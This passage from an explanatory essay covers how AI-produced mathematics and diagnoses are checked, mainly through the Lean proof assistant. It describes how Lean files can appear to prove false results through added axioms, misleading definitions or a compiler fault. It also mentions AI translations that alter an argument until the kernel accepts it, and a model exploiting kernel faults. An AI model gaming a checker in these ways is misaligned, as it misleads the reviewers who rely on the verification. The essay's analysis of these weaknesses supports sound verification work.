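The loss was smaller for stronger models, and these personalities were deliberately odd, so the result does not show that a role like Dr. Challenger is harmful. That role gives the model a task, looking for contrary evidence, while a personality mostly affects how the model sounds.

A case from the *Science* study shows how such duties can help. A patient had repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and loose teeth that had begun falling out. According to DoNews, GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation that combined several causes. The panel connected the bleeding gums and lost teeth with the patient's gastric bypass operation and a diet with little fruit. It suspected scurvy, which a blood test for vitamin C confirmed.

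GPT-5 played every doctor on that panel, so it had already learned the signs of scurvy when it failed to diagnose the disease alone. The panel's procedure made it consider symptoms that its first explanation had left out, and the blood test then supplied a fact that discussion could not. If the model had never learned that scurvy makes gums bleed, Dr. Challenger could not have raised it either. Members of a real team may each know something the others don't, although they may fail to share it, as Stasser and Titus's students did.

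In the dam example, a model playing the engineer could object that nobody has compared the flood estimate with past floods at neighbouring dams. If the authority finds and adds those records, the comparison may show that the estimate is too low. Without them, the simulated engineer has only the same knowledge as the simulated hydrologist and will probably approve the estimate.

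## AI-written proofs checked by computer

Mathematicians can check a model's reasoning with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. The program is not trained on human-written text, so it cannot absorb common misconceptions, and a persuasive style does not affect its result. Even GPT-5 approved some incorrect steps when it graded olympiad solutions, but a proof assistant that works correctly does not accept any incorrect steps.

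### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*. Its users write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and they can build on Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, gives a complete example in one line:

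`theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The theorem's name comes first, then the statement, then the proof after the := sign. The proof is the word rfl, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. Lean checks it by applying the definitions until both sides look the same. It builds the whole numbers by starting at 0 and repeatedly taking the next number, and it defines addition by two rules: n + 0 is n, and n plus the number after m is the number after n + m. So 2 + 2 is the number after 2 + 1, which is the number after the number after 2, which is 4. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, the two sides no longer match and Lean rejects the file.

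A small part of Lean called the kernel does this checking. It checks the output of AI models and of the programs that help people write proofs, so neither needs to be small or reliable. A model that makes many mistakes will take longer to find a proof, but its mistakes don't make the kernel more likely to accept a wrong one.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an AI model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. None of the three came with Lean code, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out, and Lean's kernel is designed to catch errors of this kind.

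### The invariant subspace problem

A rotation of ordinary space leaves its axis where it was. An invariant subspace of a linear operator, such as this rotation, is a line, plane or larger space of the same kind that the operator maps into itself. In a complex space of finite dimension two or more, every linear operator has an invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. The invariant subspace problem is whether this is still true in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, whose points are infinite lists of complex numbers that still have lengths and angles. The operator must be bounded, meaning it never stretches a vector by more than some fixed factor, and the subspace must be closed, meaning it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points.

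People had found this problem hard to get right. In January 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that such a subspace always exists, but they withdrew the paper because they could not close a gap that came to light within days. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had helped to settle the question for the wider class of Banach spaces, posted a paper in which he claimed the same result. Mathematicians have still not accepted it, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026).

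An internal research model from Anthropic's Claude series proved the opposite on 14 November 2026. Nine days earlier, while working on the problem, it had read a construction from an October result by OpenAI. That result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces. A subspace is hyperinvariant if every operator that commutes with the original one maps it into itself. An operator can lack these and still have ordinary invariant subspaces. OpenAI had separated the blocks of its construction with projections that commute with the operator, and the image of such a projection is always an invariant subspace. Claude instead coupled copies of a block through small perturbations. Its operator is the limit of operators built from larger and larger finite-dimensional pieces. The proof assumes that an invariant subspace exists and derives a contradiction.

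Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and worked with Claude to improve the writing. On 2 December the company posted a five-page paper signed by Claude, along with a version in Lean. The Lean version proves every step using only Lean's three standard axioms, and two external checkers accepted its main theorems.

*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes a further check by Go Check Yourself, a small independent website. The auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three kernels: Lean's official one, one written in the programming language Rust, and one written in Lean itself. All three accepted it. To make sure the Rust kernel could reject a proof, the auditors withheld one of the axioms the proof needs, and the kernel rejected it.

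They also removed the word "closed" from the theorem. Without that word the theorem is false, because every operator T then has an invariant subspace. For any nonzero vector v, the finite linear combinations of v, T(v), T(T(v)) and so on form a subspace that T maps into itself, and this subspace is too small to fill the whole space. Lean correctly rejected the proof of the altered theorem.

Claude's theorem contradicts Enflo's 2023 paper. After more than three years, human readers had not settled whether Enflo's paper was correct. The kernels' check of Claude's proof did not depend on the dispute or on either author's reputation.

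### Stating the right theorem

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem in the file, but not that this theorem is the one people wanted to know about. Anthropic acknowledges in its files on the invariant subspace problem that no machine compares the Lean statement with the one in the paper. The files also list differences between the two versions. For example, the Lean proof takes the limit in a weaker sense, and one of its estimates contains an extra factor of two. These differences affect the proof rather than the theorem, so they give little reason to doubt the result.

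A small omission in the statement itself would be much more serious. *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of open problems written in Lean, already included this problem. Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem* explains that its version requires a space of at least two dimensions, because a one-dimensional space has no subspaces except zero and itself. Without that condition, anyone could have "solved" the problem with a one-dimensional example, and the kernel would have accepted the solution.

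Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, though a reader who saw a paper with a file of checked code could easily have assumed so.

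The exponential time hypothesis says roughly that no method can solve a certain kind of logic puzzle much faster than by trying every combination. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved it. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean file proves a slower running time than its paper gives, with (log log n)² in the exponent where the paper has log log n. The slower time still disproves the hypothesis, but Lean's kernel did not check the faster time claimed in the paper.

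Anthropic's paper on the hypothesis describes its Lean proof as "written by AI models and reviewed by other instances of the same models". AI models also compared the Lean version with the printed one. The kernel had removed the danger of shared errors from the proof, but the comparison was still exposed to them. If Claude misunderstood the hypothesis when it wrote the formal statement, another copy could easily misunderstand it in the same way, as many coding agents did when they calculated the wrong circle.

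Anthropic kept the file with the statement short so a person could compare it with the paper. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. Another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, noticed that both Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers used one more like an ordinary computer. He later supplied checked proofs that connect the two, although Claude agents wrote the connecting part.

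A theorem's formal statement is more reliable if other people wrote it before the proof existed. Mathlib already contained a reviewed definition of the Riemann hypothesis when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with Claude in November 2026. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) calls this the proof's strongest point. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines, and nobody can yet explain why it works. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, nevertheless said he was more confident in it than in any other proof he had encountered. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that when Claude wrote a Lean version of the known proof of that theorem, a program confirmed that its statement matched Mathlib's.

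The argument printed in a paper can be wrong even when the formal statement is correct and its proof has been accepted. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, whose Lean version does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though a mathematician can still check one short statement. The Lean version is enough for a reader who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to reuse the paper's method has to check the paper as well.

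### Faults and tricks in the checking

Sonny wrote seven tiny files to show how a file can mislead a reader who sees only that Lean built it successfully. One is a valid proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is a prime number.

| Files | How the file works | What catches the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An honest proof | Nothing to catch |
| 3 | Misleading definitions or types | Only reading the statement and definitions |
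| 2 | An added axiom or a placeholder for a missing proof | A list of everything the proof assumes |
| 1 | A way of skipping the kernel | Running the result through a kernel again |

A wrong definition can make a valid proof misleading. If a file defines a prime as a number with no divisors except 1 and itself, then a proof that 1 is prime is valid. A second kernel would not catch the error, because it would use the same definition, just as a second Ariane program would have followed the same incomplete specification.

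A second kernel does help against faults in the checking program, and Lean has had such faults. The Xena post mentions one in the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes another outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the function's definition in Lean gives an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used both results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so Lean then accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long.

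The trick was visible in a list of the proof's axioms, which included a fourth axiom that makes Lean trust the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days. Nobody seems to have measured how often different kernels share faults, so multiplying their failure rates would be as unsafe as it is for aircraft software. But for a false theorem to pass, the model would have to find and exploit a fault in every kernel that checked it, whether by accident or deliberately.

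### Software, experiments and professional judgements

Some answers are so easy to check that they hardly need a proof assistant. In July 2026 Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, with a counterexample 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. The conjecture says that a map made of polynomials can be reversed by another such map if a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. Although finding the counterexample may have taken a great deal of ability, a reader can check it with algebra alone, by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different points map to the same point.

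Software tests also depend on something outside the model, because the program either gives the expected output or doesn't. But they cover only the cases that somebody tries, which is how the wrong-circle mistake got past the acceptance tests. A proof can cover every possible input, though only for the property it states. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* mentions that engineers have used proof assistants on cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems. Most programs get at best a mixture of tests and proofs. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a web application whose developer relied on existing test suites to decide whether it worked and proved only a few of its properties.

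A laboratory experiment adds facts that were in neither the model nor its training data. The blood test for vitamin C did this in the scurvy case, and a question about a visible detail in a medical image does it on a smaller scale by making the model process the image again. Unlike a proof, an experiment can give a wrong result by chance or because of a faulty instrument, and its result may not hold under other conditions. Someone also has to choose what to measure, and if a model's interpretation of the problem is wrong, the experiment it proposes may test the wrong thing.

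Such checks can cover parts of medical, legal and policy judgements. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, a library search can show whether a court ruling exists, and a program can verify the arithmetic in a budget. The complete judgement is much harder to check. A doctor who recommends an operation will see how the patient fares afterwards but never how the same patient would have fared without it. A lawyer may argue that a company took "reasonable care", but that term has no exact definition to put into Lean, and the court's eventual decision is another human judgement. In policy, people may agree on every fact and still disagree about how much to spend to prevent a death.

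Even a proved theorem may not settle a practical question. Anthropic released four papers in late 2026 with Lean-checked results about the mathematics behind newer kinds of encryption. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points out that a method that is faster for sufficiently large problems may still be unable to break any encryption in use. Whether a bank should replace its encryption also depends on the cost and on how long its data must stay secret.

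The water authority could have a model write the engineering calculation for its dam in Lean and prove that the stresses in the wall stay below a safe limit for a given flood. Lean's kernel would catch a sign error or a missing factor, and the proof would probably be more reliable than an engineer's reading of the same calculation. But the proof would assume the size of the flood. If the model took that figure from a formula that does not suit the region, the kernel would accept a valid proof that the dam can withstand a flood smaller than the one it will face.
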